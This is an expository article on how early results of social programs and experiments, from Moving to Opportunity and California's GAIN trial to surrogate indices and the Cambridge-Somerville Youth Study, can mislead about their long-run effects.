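The benefit of better kindergarten classrooms lasted into adulthood even though later test scores showed little of it. Chetty and colleagues suggest this happened because those classrooms also taught habits, such as working hard and not disrupting lessons, that employers reward but later tests hardly measure.

Fourth- and eighth-grade teachers rated some STAR pupils on effort, initiative, class participation and whether they seemed to value school. The table shows how much one extra percentile of kindergarten class quality raised pupils' rank on each measure, with standard errors in parentheses.

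| Measure | Fourth grade | Eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Math and reading scores | 0.05 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.04) |
| Teachers' ratings of behavior | 0.15 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.05) |

Only the effects on behavior were statistically significant. Among pupils with the same test scores, those whose behavior was rated one percentile higher in fourth grade earned on average $88 more a year, but the ratings did little to predict eighth-grade scores. This would explain how the benefit could be missing from the tests but still appear in wages.

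But this explanation covers only part of the gain. The effect on fourth-grade behavior predicts $139 of the extra $483 a year, and the effect on fourth-grade scores predicts $40, which leaves more than half unexplained. Behavior was measured roughly, which would make its share look too small, and the ratings cover fewer than a third of the children who started in kindergarten. The researchers also stress that they have not shown that improving behavior raises earnings, since a good classroom might improve both behavior and some unmeasured skill that employers pay for. Evidence from more programs is needed to tell whether such skills generally fade more slowly than test scores.

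Research on individual teachers supports the same conclusion. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2016), Kirabo Jackson measured teachers' effects on attendance and conduct. He found that these effects help predict pupils' later outcomes even after accounting for the teachers' effects on test scores. A school that ranked its teachers by test scores alone would therefore undervalue those who mainly improve attendance and conduct. Schools already record absences and suspensions, so they could take account of this contribution within a year, without waiting for tax records.

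## Moving to Opportunity: neighborhood moves whose effect on earnings appeared late

For more than a decade, researchers tested and interviewed the children in Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment of the 1990s, and found little benefit to their schooling and none to their earnings. But once those who had moved before age 13 reached their mid-twenties, tax records of their adult earnings pointed to a gain of about 31 percent. Those who had moved as teenagers seemed, if anything, to earn less because of the move, and neither result showed in the average across all ages.

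### The vouchers and the draw

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the experiment in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It followed a Chicago program called Gautreaux, which had helped public housing residents move to less segregated areas. The results looked promising, but nobody had assigned those families at random. For the new experiment, HUD enrolled 4,604 families with children between 1994 and 1998, all living in public or similar housing in neighborhoods where at least 40 percent of residents were poor. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, describe the three groups in the draw:

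- **Restricted voucher:** a rent subsidy that a family could use only in a neighborhood with a poverty rate below 10 percent, plus help from a local nonprofit in finding a home. After a year the family could move anywhere.
- **Regular voucher:** the standard federal rent subsidy, known as Section 8, with no limit on where the family lived.
- **Control:** no voucher, though the family could stay in public housing.

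Families had four to six months to find an apartment, and many did not find one or did not try. Among those with children under 13, 48 percent used the restricted voucher and 66 percent the regular one. About three-quarters of the parents had named getting away from gangs and drugs as a main reason for wanting to move.

The moves took children to much less poor neighborhoods. A year after the draw, the younger control children lived in neighborhoods where half the residents were poor. The poverty rate was 36 percentage points lower for children who moved with a restricted voucher and 23 points lower for those who moved with a regular one. These gaps narrowed as control families left the projects and some movers went back to poorer areas, and they averaged 22 and 12 points over the years up to age 18.

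### What HUD had found by 2011

The final evaluation followed the families for 10 to 15 years. HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program*, a summary of that evaluation, reports clear gains in safety and health. Among families who moved with a restricted voucher, the share who had recently seen people using or selling drugs nearby was 13 percentage points below the control group's 31 percent. The adults, nearly all of them women, had less psychological distress and lower rates of severe obesity and diabetes, but not of asthma or high blood pressure. Girls' mental health improved, but boys' did not.

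Neither voucher had a significant effect on the employment or earnings of the adults or the grown children, and math and reading scores were similar in all three groups. One likely reason for the similar scores is that the movers' schools were only slightly better, still below the 25th percentile on state tests. HUD concluded that a lack of skills and education might have kept these families out of work more than distance from jobs did. HUD's interim evaluation, *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration* (2003), and the studies around it had likewise found no gain in adults' earnings, though mental health improved.

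### The children's tax records

Chetty and colleagues linked the children to federal tax records up to 2012, the kind of data Chetty had used to follow the Project STAR pupils. HUD had collected the families' social security numbers before the draw, so the researchers could find about 85 percent of the children, with no significant difference between the randomized groups. They split the children by age at the draw, with the cutoff at 13. The younger group averaged eight years old and the older group 15.

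The table shows the effects on yearly earnings from age 24 and on college attendance. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Under 13 at the draw | 13 to 18 at the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's yearly earnings | $11,270 | $15,882 |
| Offer of a restricted voucher | +$1,624 (662) | −$967 (854) |
| Moving with a restricted voucher | +$3,477 (1,418) | −$2,427 (2,154) |
| Offer of a regular voucher | +$1,109 (676) | −$1,133 (922) |
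| Moving with a regular voucher | +$1,723 (1,052) | −$2,051 (1,674) |
| Control group in college, ages 18 to 20 | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| Offer of a restricted voucher, effect on college | +2.5 points (1.1) | −4.3 points (1.7) |

For the younger children, the offer of a restricted voucher raised earnings by 14 percent, and moving with one raised them by 31 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from about $700 to $6,250 a year, or 6 to 56 percent. Adjusting for 52 background characteristics cuts the estimate by about a fifth, mainly because parents in the restricted-voucher group happened to be slightly better educated. After that adjustment, the effect on employer-reported wages alone is no longer significant (p = 0.11).

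Other outcomes also improved. Girls who moved young with a restricted voucher were 26 percent less likely to become single mothers. The regular voucher reduced neighborhood poverty and raised earnings about half as much as the restricted one, as one would expect if the neighborhood were the cause. However, the regular voucher's effect on earnings is not statistically significant by itself.

Among the older children, the loss in earnings could be due to chance, but the fall in college attendance is less likely to be. The parents' earnings did not change. For parents who moved with a restricted voucher, the data rule out a gain of more than about 12 percent, and their earnings showed no sign of growing with more years in better neighborhoods. The children's later gains therefore did not come from higher family income during childhood.

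### Why the earlier evaluations missed it

The final evaluation's earnings data ended in 2008, when a child who had been eight in 1996 was only 20. Chetty and colleagues reran their analysis under the same limits as the earlier researchers. Each row gives the effect of being offered a restricted voucher.

| Children included | When researchers measured earnings | Effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
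| Under 13 at the draw | Age 24 and over, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 (662) |
| All ages | Age 24 and over, 2008–2012 | +$303 (578) |
| Under 13 at the draw | Age 24 and over, 2008 only | +$1,841 (1,340) |
| All ages | Age 24 and over, 2008 only | −$237 (757) |
| Under 13 at the draw | Ages 16 to 21, up to 2012 | −$31 (230) |
| All ages | Ages 16 to 21, 2008 only | −$286 (411) |

Researchers could not have detected the effect in teenagers' wages, because it did not exist yet. At 16 to 21, those who had moved young earned no more than the control group, and some were in college instead of working. A gap then opened and widened steadily through their twenties. Over five years, the younger control children's earnings grew by $4,002, and the offer of a restricted voucher added $1,309 to that growth.

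Waiting until the children were older would not have been enough either, if researchers had kept all ages together. The younger children supplied 8,420 yearly earnings records and the older ones 11,623. A simple weighted average of the two effects is

(8,420 × $1,624 − 11,623 × $967) ÷ 20,043 ≈ $120

The researchers' pooled estimate is $303, with a standard error nearly twice as large. The vouchers probably raised earnings for one group of children and may have lowered them for the other, but someone who read only the pooled estimate would conclude that they had no effect.

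An analysis in 2008 that split the children by their age at the move would also have failed to detect the effect. By then, only 552 earnings records existed for children who had moved young and reached 24. The estimate was already about the right size, but its standard error was too large to distinguish it from zero. Detecting the effect required both the longer wait and the split by age.

The boys' results changed direction twice. One to three and a half years after the voucher lottery, young boys in the restricted-voucher group had fewer behavior problems than the control group. As teenagers they did moderately worse on risky behavior and education. As adults they earned $1,679 more (p = 0.085), contrary to what the teenage results suggested. Chetty and colleagues speculate that teenage misdeeds do a boy less harm in a middle-class neighborhood, where second chances are easier to get.

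### How firm the age pattern is

Researchers had already searched this experiment for effects by city, race and sex, so a significant result from a new split deserves suspicion. Chetty and colleagues answer partly by explaining why they split the children by age. Chetty and Hendren's earlier study of families who moved across the United States had found larger gains for younger children, so the team expected the same in this experiment.

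They also ran a permutation test, as Heckman's group did for Perry, reshuffling the voucher assignments 5,000 times among the families in each city. After each shuffle they checked 12 subgroups (two age groups, two sexes, five cities and three racial groups) on five outcomes, including earnings, college attendance and marriage. Fewer than 1 percent of shuffles produced a subgroup that matched the statistical strength of the younger children's actual results on all five outcomes.

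That is good evidence that moving young had some effect, but weaker evidence of an effect on earnings in particular. In a joint test across all the subgroups, the restricted voucher's effect on individual earnings had a p-value of 0.11, compared with 0.009 for household income and 0.017 for college attendance.

The cut-off at 13 is not a cliff. Setting it at 12 or 14 gives similar results, and in a model where the effect changes steadily with age,

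effect of the offer on yearly earnings = $4,823 − $364 × age at the draw

so an offer at age six adds about $2,640 a year, and the effect reaches zero just after 13. The $364 has a standard error of $200. Nobody in the earnings data was younger than six at the draw, so the $4,823 for a newborn is an extrapolation. There were too few children of each age to show whether the decline is really a straight line.

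The experiment also can't settle why younger children gained more. Chetty and colleagues favor the explanation that each year in a better neighborhood helps a child, while the move itself does a fixed amount of harm by cutting off friends and familiar places. A child who moves at eight has ten years of childhood left to make up for that harm, while a child who moves at 15 has three. But children who moved earlier also spent more years in the new neighborhood, so the data fit equally well with moving being more disruptive for teenagers. The kinds of families that used their vouchers may also have differed by the children's age. Because a lottery decided which families were offered vouchers, the experiment still shows that the offer helped young children more than teenagers.

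The 31 percent figure assumes that an offer had no effect on families who did not use it, an assumption that nobody can test and that the 14 percent figure does not need. The families who moved were also more unhappy with their apartments and more confident of finding another, so the 31 percent figure describes people who were keen to go. Chetty and colleagues convert the 31 percent gain into a lifetime gain of $302,000 per child, with a present value of $99,000 at age eight, by assuming that the percentage gain in the mid-twenties lasts for a whole career. If the gain keeps growing, as it did through the twenties, this estimate is too low, but no one had observed these children past their early thirties.

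The 2016 analysis also left out the youngest 2,673 of the 11,276 children because they had not turned 21 by 2012. All of them are now in their late twenties or older, so a repeat of the analysis could include them and test the prediction that they gained the most.

### Other moves and newer follow-ups

Chetty and Hendren's study, which first suggested the age split, covered more than five million families who moved between US counties. Its estimates of the gain from each year in a better area are far more precise than the experiment's, and the total gain from moving falls roughly linearly with the child's age at the move. Unlike the experiment, it found gains even for teenagers, perhaps because it compared families who had all moved a long way, which cancels out the disruption of moving. Its weakness is that parents chose where and when to go.

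Forced moves avoid that difficulty. When Chicago demolished some of its public housing, the families had to leave and received vouchers for private apartments. In *Moved to Opportunity*, Chyn (2018) compared their children with children in nearby public housing that stayed up, and argues that better neighborhoods also benefit children whose families did not volunteer to move. The displaced children were 9 percent more likely to be employed as adults, according to an abstract quoted by Equitable Growth, a research organization.

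In a different Chicago study, Jacob, Kapustin and Ludwig examined a lottery for regular vouchers among families already in private housing. Chetty and colleagues report that winning had little effect on the children's long-term outcomes. Families often use such vouchers to rent a better apartment in the same neighborhood, so the result suggests that a voucher does little for children's long-term outcomes without a change of neighborhood. It does not contradict the Moving to Opportunity experiment.

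The newest large study concerns families whose neighborhood changed instead. Under a federal program called HOPE VI, HUD spent more than $17 billion between 1993 and 2010 replacing 262 run-down public housing projects with a mix of public and market-rate homes. DeSmith (2026), in *How design of public housing can lift future prospects of children*, reports that researchers found children who moved into the new public units later earned about 16 percent more, while adults' incomes did not change. Rosalsky (2026), in *New research examines long-term effects of federal housing program from the 1990s*, puts the gain at about 3 percent for each childhood year in a rebuilt neighborhood and about 50 percent for a child who grew up there from birth. The new homes were not assigned by lottery, and many of the original families had to leave, so the families who got one may have differed from those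 who did not.

Early results from HOPE VI would have been misleading. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) shows that average incomes in the rebuilt neighborhoods rose because richer people moved in, while the adults living in public housing there saw no income gains. The higher average was not a good reason to call the program a success, nor would the adults' flat incomes have been a good reason to call it a failure.

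Another trial now involves the same wait. Creating Moves to Opportunity, a program in Washington State, helps families with housing vouchers move to areas where children have historically grown up to do well. It led many more families to move to such areas, and the effect was still large after three years. Miller and Verma (2026), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, plan to follow the families for up to seven years, measuring housing, parents' earnings and children's school performance. In the 1990s experiment, parents' earnings and children's test scores did not improve, even though the younger children later earned more. If they do not improve in Washington either, we will still know little about whether the children will benefit.

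## California's job programs and the surrogate index method

Moving to Opportunity's early results missed a gain that came later, but early results can also show a lead that doesn't last. In California's welfare-to-work experiment of the late 1980s, Riverside County pushed people into jobs quickly and had larger early gains than counties that put more weight on education and training. That advantage disappeared over nine years. Economists later used the same experiment to test the surrogate index, a method for predicting long-run effects from short-run ones. With a year and a half of data, its estimate came close to Riverside's average effect over nine years.

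### Jobs first or training first

Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a California program that helped welfare recipients find work. MDRC ran a trial of it in six counties, randomly assigning people within each county either to have access to GAIN's services or to a control group without access. Riverside's staff encouraged people to take any job they found, while other counties focused more on building skills through training. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) describe Riverside as "widely heralded" for the largest effects on earnings.

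Random assignment within each county makes the estimate of that county's effect trustworthy, but not the comparison between counties. People weren't randomly assigned to Riverside or Los Angeles, and the counties' participants differed in ethnicity and in how much they had worked before. A gap in effects between two counties could therefore come from the programs, the participants or the local job markets.

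Riverside's trial had 4,405 people in the program group and 1,040 in the control group. State unemployment insurance records show their employment and earnings in each of the next 36 quarters, or nine years. Athey and colleagues give the program's average effect over the first six quarters, the first 12, and so on. Converting these averages to running totals and subtracting each total from the next gives the effect in each period. These estimates are rough because rounding in the published averages can shift an employment figure by about half a percentage point.

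| Time since the draw | Effect on share employed | Effect on quarterly earnings, 1999 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| First 1.5 years | +11.7 points | +$327 |
| 1.5 to 3 years | +9.9 points | +$381 |
| 3 to 4.5 years | +6.9 points | +$313 |
| 4.5 to 6 years | +5.5 points | +$268 |
| 6 to 7.5 years | +2.5 points | +$144 |
| 7.5 to 9 years | +1.9 points | +$62 |

About 16 percent of the first period's employment effect remained in the last period (1.9 ÷ 11.7). The figures for that period are probably too small to distinguish from zero, since even the nine-year average has a standard error of about one point.

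Participants still benefited despite this fade-out. Averaged over all 36 quarters, Riverside raised employment by 6.4 percentage points and earnings by $249 a quarter, or about $9,000 per person in total. People kept the money they had earned in the early years even after the gap closed, whereas a higher preschool test score matters mainly for what it leads to later.

The nine-year records changed the conclusion about which approach was better. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000), a working paper, adjusted for differences between the counties' participants and found that work-first programs did better in the early years but that this advantage "disappears in later years." The published version, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2006), went further and found that training was more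 beneficial in the longer term.

If Riverside's advantage disappears, its early earnings gains still count in its favor. If the advantage reverses and training pulls ahead, which approach is better depends on how long training's lead lasts and how much training costs. Both findings rely on statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the program type from the effect of the county that ran it, so they are weaker evidence than Riverside's own fade-out, which was measured by random assignment.

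### Job search and training in other programs

One state's experience could be unusual, but a much larger body of evidence shows a similar pattern. *What Works?* (David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, 2018) pooled more than 200 evaluations, from many countries, of programs for unemployed people. It sorted the estimates by how long after the program researchers measured the outcome: within a year, one to two years, or more than two years.

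Average effects on employment were close to zero in the first year and became clearly positive two to three years after the program ended. Programs that help people look for work, or threaten to cut their benefits if they don't, had roughly the same effect throughout. Training had small effects at first and larger ones later. An evaluator who stopped at one year would therefore tend to overrate job-search help relative to training.

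Part of the reason is that someone who spends six months in a classroom is not working during that time, while the control group is looking for jobs. Training can therefore reduce employment at first even if it later raises it, and the early loss is a poor measure of the skills people are gaining.

Card, Kluve and Weber compared different programs for different people, and many of the underlying studies did not use random assignment. Countries may send their more employable people to training. Researchers may also be more likely to keep following programs that look promising, which could bias the long-term results. But Card, Kluve and Weber's result and the GAIN result have different weaknesses, and both are evidence against judging training after a year.

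### How the surrogate index works

According to a World Bank blog post, the usual problem is that researchers report a gain of 0.2 SD in test scores when people want to know whether the children will find better jobs. That answer takes a long time to get, and the delay may affect what researchers study. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) cites work by Budish and colleagues showing that scientists may prioritize interventions they can evaluate on short-run outcomes.

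A surrogate is a short-run outcome that stands in for a long-run one, as tumor size stands in for survival in some cancer trials. Athey and colleagues combine several surrogates into one index, using a second data set in which the long-run outcome is already known:

1. Run a trial and record several short-run outcomes, such as employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.
2. Find other data on similar people that include the same short-run outcomes and also the long-run one. These data need not show who took part in any program.
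3. Estimate in the other data how the short-run outcomes and people's background together predict the long-run outcome.
4. Use that rule to predict the long-run outcome of everyone in the trial.
5. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

The formula is

estimated long-run effect = average predicted outcome in the program group − average predicted outcome in the control group

If the prediction rule is a weighted sum, the program's predicted long-run effect is its effect on each short-run outcome multiplied by that outcome's weight, all added together. Dynarski and colleagues did this with a single outcome when they predicted Project STAR's effect on college attendance from its effect on early test scores.

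Evaluators who find a gain in reading, no gain in math and a fall in absences tend to play down the results that are not significant and judge informally how much the rest matter. The index instead weights each result by how well it predicts the outcome people care about.

Because the trial is randomized, the effects on the short-run outcomes are sound. The step to the long run needs two more assumptions:

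- **Surrogacy.** The short-run outcomes carry the program's whole effect. If two people have the same background and the same short-run outcomes, their expected long-run outcomes are the same, whether or not they were in the program.
- **Comparability.** The prediction rule holds across samples. The same background and short-run outcomes go with the same average long-run outcome in the trial as in the other data.

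*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions require one relationship to stay constant, surrogacy across the program and control groups and comparability across the two data sets. The paper objects that those data sets may differ greatly.

Surrogacy can fail when a program affects the long-run outcome through a path that no early measure captures. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller classes, which may raise earnings through habits that tests miss. It can also fail when something else drives both the early and the late outcome. Children from richer families tend to have higher test scores and higher earnings. A tutoring program that raises a poor child's score does not make her family richer, so a rule learned from the general population may overestimate how much her earnings will rise.

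Using several short-run outcomes reduces the first danger. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with online advertising. In past data, people who clicked on an ad were more likely to buy the product, but a misleading headline attracts clicks without creating interest in buying. An index based only on clicks would rate the misleading ad too highly. Including the time people then spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. Similarly, using several different tests makes it harder for a school to look good by drilling pupils for one of them.

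Adding more early measures doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, and researchers normally can't test it. The trial lacks the long-run outcome, and the other data don't record who was in the program, so combining them can't show whether the program had an effect that the early measures missed.

### An example in which the index has the wrong sign

Suppose a jobs-first program has 100 participants and a control group of 100. The program steers its participants away from courses and into work, while some people in the control group take a vocational course that benefits them later. The only short-run outcome recorded is whether each person had a job after one year. The numbers below are invented.

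| | Program group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Employed after one year | 60 people, who earn $14,000 in year nine | 40 people, who earn $16,000 in year nine |
| Not employed after one year | 40 people, who earn $9,000 in year nine | 60 people, who earn $11,000 in year nine |
| Average earnings in year nine | $12,000 | $13,000 |

The program's true effect is a loss of $1,000 a year. Among people with the same job status after one year, those in the program earn $2,000 less in year nine, because fewer of them took a course.

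The evaluator cannot see year nine. In the other data, people who were employed after one year went on to earn $14,800 on average, and the rest earned $10,200. These are also the averages for the trial's two groups combined, so comparability holds exactly. The predictions are

program group: 0.60 × $14,800 + 0.40 × $10,200 = $12,960

control group: 0.40 × $14,800 + 0.60 × $10,200 = $12,040

The index therefore shows a gain of $920 a year from a program that costs its participants $1,000 a year. The whole error comes from the failure of the surrogacy assumption. If the trial and the other data had both recorded who took a course, the index could have been correct.

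Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the size of this error. When the missing effect is the same for everyone, it becomes

error = missing effect × average of p(1 − p) ÷ q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of people in the trial who are in the program, and p is the chance that a person with a given short-run record is in the program. In the example, q is 0.5. Someone with a job after one year has a 60 percent chance of being in the program, and someone without one has a 40 percent chance, so p(1 − p) is 0.24 in both cases. The error is −$2,000 × 0.24 ÷ 0.25, or −$1,920, which is the difference between −$1,000 and +$920.

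The data give the formula's second factor but not the missing effect. An evaluator has to use knowledge of the program to argue for a limit on that effect, for example by asking how many people gave up a course and what such a course is usually worth.

### The test on Riverside

Athey and colleagues could test the method on GAIN because they had nine years of results. They hid the long-run outcomes of the Riverside participants and used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the method's other data set, ignoring which of them had been in the program. They then predicted Riverside's effect on average employment over the 36 quarters, using different numbers of early quarters, and compared the predictions with the true effect of 6.4 points. They also calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

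| Early quarters used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |
| True nine-year average | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect. It took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true effect, while the index took five. Results for earnings were similar. With six quarters of data, the index estimate was $239 a quarter, compared with a true effect of $249 and a naive estimate of $327. With only one quarter of data, though, the index was further off than the naive estimate.

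This is a good result, but the test was easier than it sounds because the outcome, average employment over all nine years, includes the early quarters used to predict it. The first six quarters alone contributed 11.7 × 6 ÷ 36, or about 2.0 of the 6.4 points. Without them, the index implied an average effect of about 5.0 points over the remaining 30 quarters, and the actual effect was about 5.3. So the index did predict quarters it had no data on. But the effect fell from about 10 points to 2 over those quarters, and the test doesn't show whether the index would have predicted how small it was by year nine.

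Athey and colleagues explain that with all 36 quarters as surrogates, the index must equal the true effect, but their table gives 5.8 points for the index and 6.4 for the true effect. The 0.6-point gap may come from how they adjusted for people's background, but it is twice the index's error at six quarters, so the close match there is partly luck.

They also tested the two assumptions, which they could do only because they had the hidden outcomes. To test surrogacy, they checked whether being in the program still predicted Riverside participants' long-run employment after adjusting for early outcomes. Adjusting for one quarter of early outcomes left 5.2 points of the effect unexplained. Adjusting for six quarters left 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. That is consistent with surrogacy, but also with an unexplained effect of up to 2 points.

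The data fit the comparability assumption less well. Among people with the same background and the same outcomes in the first six quarters, those in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 percentage points lower over the nine years than those in the other counties, and they earned $74 less a quarter. Both gaps were about three standard errors or more from zero. The article calls this a violation of surrogacy, but the test is for comparability.

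The index could still come close because a uniform gap does not bias the estimated effect. If everyone in Riverside works 1.1 points less than predicted, the prediction is too high by the same amount in both groups, and the error cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The error would not cancel if the gap varied with people's early records. For example, if quick jobs in Riverside led to less steady work than jobs elsewhere, the index would overstate the program's effect. The test measures only the average gap, so it cannot show whether the gap varies in this way.

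Without the assumptions, six quarters of data would not have shown whether the effect on employment was positive or negative. Athey and colleagues calculate that the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points if surrogacy might fail to any degree, and anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4 points if only comparability is in doubt.

The original dispute over GAIN was about which type of program was better, and a prediction for one county does not settle that. Athey and colleagues conclude that a single index also predicts how long-run effects differ between counties, but the detailed results in the article are for Riverside. They hope researchers will build a public library of indices, starting with the one for GAIN, and check each index against several programs with known long-run results. For job training, researchers might find that six quarters of employment and earnings data are usually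 enough to predict long-run effects.

Short-run outcomes are much harder to choose for children's programs, because children have no early earnings to use. An index built from Boston's state test scores would have predicted no effect on college, since preschool did not change the scores. Earnings at ages 16 to 21 would have predicted no effect for the young movers in Moving to Opportunity. A later section covers how well children's test gains predict adult gains across many programs.

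### Trials in poorer countries

Economists have since tested the method more widely, on nine long-running randomized trials in development economics. In each trial they compared a direct estimate of the long-run effect with an estimate from a surrogate index. They varied the short-run outcomes, the prediction method and the data used to learn the prediction rule.

The index was too low on average with every method the economists used, and it underestimated positive long-run effects by about 0.05 SD. They suggest this happened because the data lacked some short-run outcomes and the prediction rules understated how strongly early outcomes are linked to late ones. There was suggestive evidence that errors were smaller for simpler programs. A rule that predicted long-run outcomes more accurately in the other data did not produce a smaller error, so a good statistical fit does not prove that the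 index is right about a program.

The index was much more precise than the direct estimate because it leaves out chance events late in life that have nothing to do with the program. Its standard errors were on average 52 percent as large, the same improvement an evaluator would get from almost four times as many participants (1 ÷ 0.52² ≈ 3.7).

Whether that is a good trade depends on the trial. Suppose the index is always 0.05 SD too low and the direct estimate has a standard error of s. The typical total error of the index is then

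√(0.05² + (0.52 × s)²)

which is smaller than s only if s is more than about 0.06 SD. In a small trial, the index may be closer to the truth than a direct measurement of the long-run outcome. In a large one, the direct measurement is better. The narrow range around an index also reflects only chance, and it does not widen if surrogacy fails.

The economists suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-run effect, which fits their nine trials but is risky as a general rule. In the invented jobs-first program above, the index was $1,920 too high. Trials with good early results are also more likely to run for many years, so the nine may include few programs whose benefits later turned into harm.

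### Online experiments

Internet companies have far more chances to compare early and late effects. Several run more than 10,000 experiments a year, usually by showing a random set of users a changed version of a product for three days to three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A typical task was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later, using a week of data on clicks, likes and return visits.

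The experts mostly agreed that an effect rarely changes sign over time. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The experts also thought published accounts overstate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

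Two months is short compared with nine years, and the companies measured agreement on a yes-or-no decision. Even the naive estimate for Riverside would have passed that test, since the program did raise employment. The mistakes in GAIN were in the size of the effect and in which approach was better.

The exceptions fall into a few groups, and changes to the quality of content are the best documented. Sigerson and colleagues describe these cases from company reports:

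- Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than other users.
- Facebook also began sending some users only the notifications it judged relevant. They spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.
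- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of the comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users first searched more, because they needed more attempts to find what they wanted, and then came back less often.

In each case the early measure recorded how much people used the product, while the change affected whether they found it worth coming back to. A surrogate index made from clicks and viewing time would probably have had the wrong sign too, a problem researchers call the surrogate paradox. The benchmark in these comparisons is also only a company's long-run outcome, such as the number of active users, and a product could keep its users without doing them any good.

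Experts at the workshop were skeptical of elaborate indices. Many doubted that data on ordinary users could ever show how early activity causes later activity, because people with more free time are more active at both points. A 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, supports their doubts. Researchers applied a range of statistical methods to observational data to estimate the long-run effect of showing more or fewer ads. Compared with the experiment's result, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The true effect after one year could be more than double the effect after two months.

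Other evidence is more favorable. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide which customers to target, then compared the results with customers' true revenue over 18 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, choosing by the index produced results similar to choosing by the true outcome. Two organizations at the workshop also reported that decisions based on such indices generally agreed with those based on long-run outcomes. The experts warned that these checks are weak, because companies have too few long experiments to detect most failures.

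They often preferred a simpler method, using the short-run effect on the outcome of interest itself, such as the change in daily users after a week. This method is hard to improve on in online settings, and managers can understand why the measure moved. In Riverside, it gave nearly twice the true effect, because the effect was shrinking and a plain average doesn't account for that. It also can't be used to evaluate a preschool's effect on adult earnings, since the children won't have any for years.

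When companies build an index, the experts preferred to learn the prediction rule from past experiments rather than from data on ordinary users. The rule then describes how the changes those experiments caused carried through to the long run, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. But learning such a rule takes a large and varied set of long experiments, which few platforms have, and social programs have far fewer long experiments than platforms do.

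## The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study: a program its participants praised and its follow-up faulted

Asking people whether a program helped them may mislead evaluators, just as clicks and return visits may mislead online platforms. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study gave several hundred Massachusetts boys a personal counselor in the late 1930s and early 1940s. Three decades later, two-thirds of the former participants who answered a questionnaire said the program had helped them. But the counseled group had done no better than similar boys without counselors on any outcome, and worse on several, including repeat offending. Two earlier follow-ups had found no clear effect, and the latest follow-up, which covers deaths into old age, did not detect the harm.

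### Cabot's experiment

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, began planning the study in 1935. Research on men released from a Massachusetts reformatory had found that 80 percent reoffended within 5 to 15 years, and Cabot wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble. He believed that a devoted adult from outside the family could steer them away from crime.

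According to Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, schools, welfare agencies, churches and police referred nearly 2,000 boys to the project, aged 5 to 13 and living in working-class areas. The project took about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a troublemaker. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 variables, such as health, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and sorted 650 of them into 325 pairs of similar boys. One boy in each pair, chosen at random, got a counselor.

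The counselors, most of them trained social workers, visited about twice a month for five and a half years on average. They advised parents, took the boys on trips and encouraged them to go to church. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of the boys got tutoring, over 100 got medical or psychiatric help, and almost half went to summer camp. The control boys got no services from the project. Cabot died just before the program started in 1939. It was planned to last ten years, but the war ended it in 1945.

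Welsh and colleagues describe a coin toss for each pair, but Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, reports that staff drew separately for only 12 pairs. They grouped most of the others into about 45 sets, listed each set in two columns and made one draw for each set to decide which column got counselors. As in Perry, there were far fewer random draws than children.

The second problem came in 1942, when wartime shortages forced the project to drop 72 pairs. Gottfredson reports that staff mostly dropped pairs in which the treated boy was doing well and needed little help. They did not consider how the control boys were doing, so the cut systematically removed successes only from the treated group. Welsh and colleagues list other criteria, including how cooperative a boy was and how far away his family had moved. The treated and control boys in the remaining 253 pairs did not differ significantly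 on a wide range of measures, but Gottfredson found that 19 of the 20 small differences she checked favored the control group.

### Two follow-ups that found little

In 1948 the project's researchers checked court records for all 325 pairs. Ninety-six treated boys had appeared in court, on a total of 264 charges, compared with 92 controls on 216 charges. Neither difference was statistically significant. Eight treated boys had gone to institutions for older offenders, compared with 15 controls. Gottfredson notes that people involved with the project thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured.

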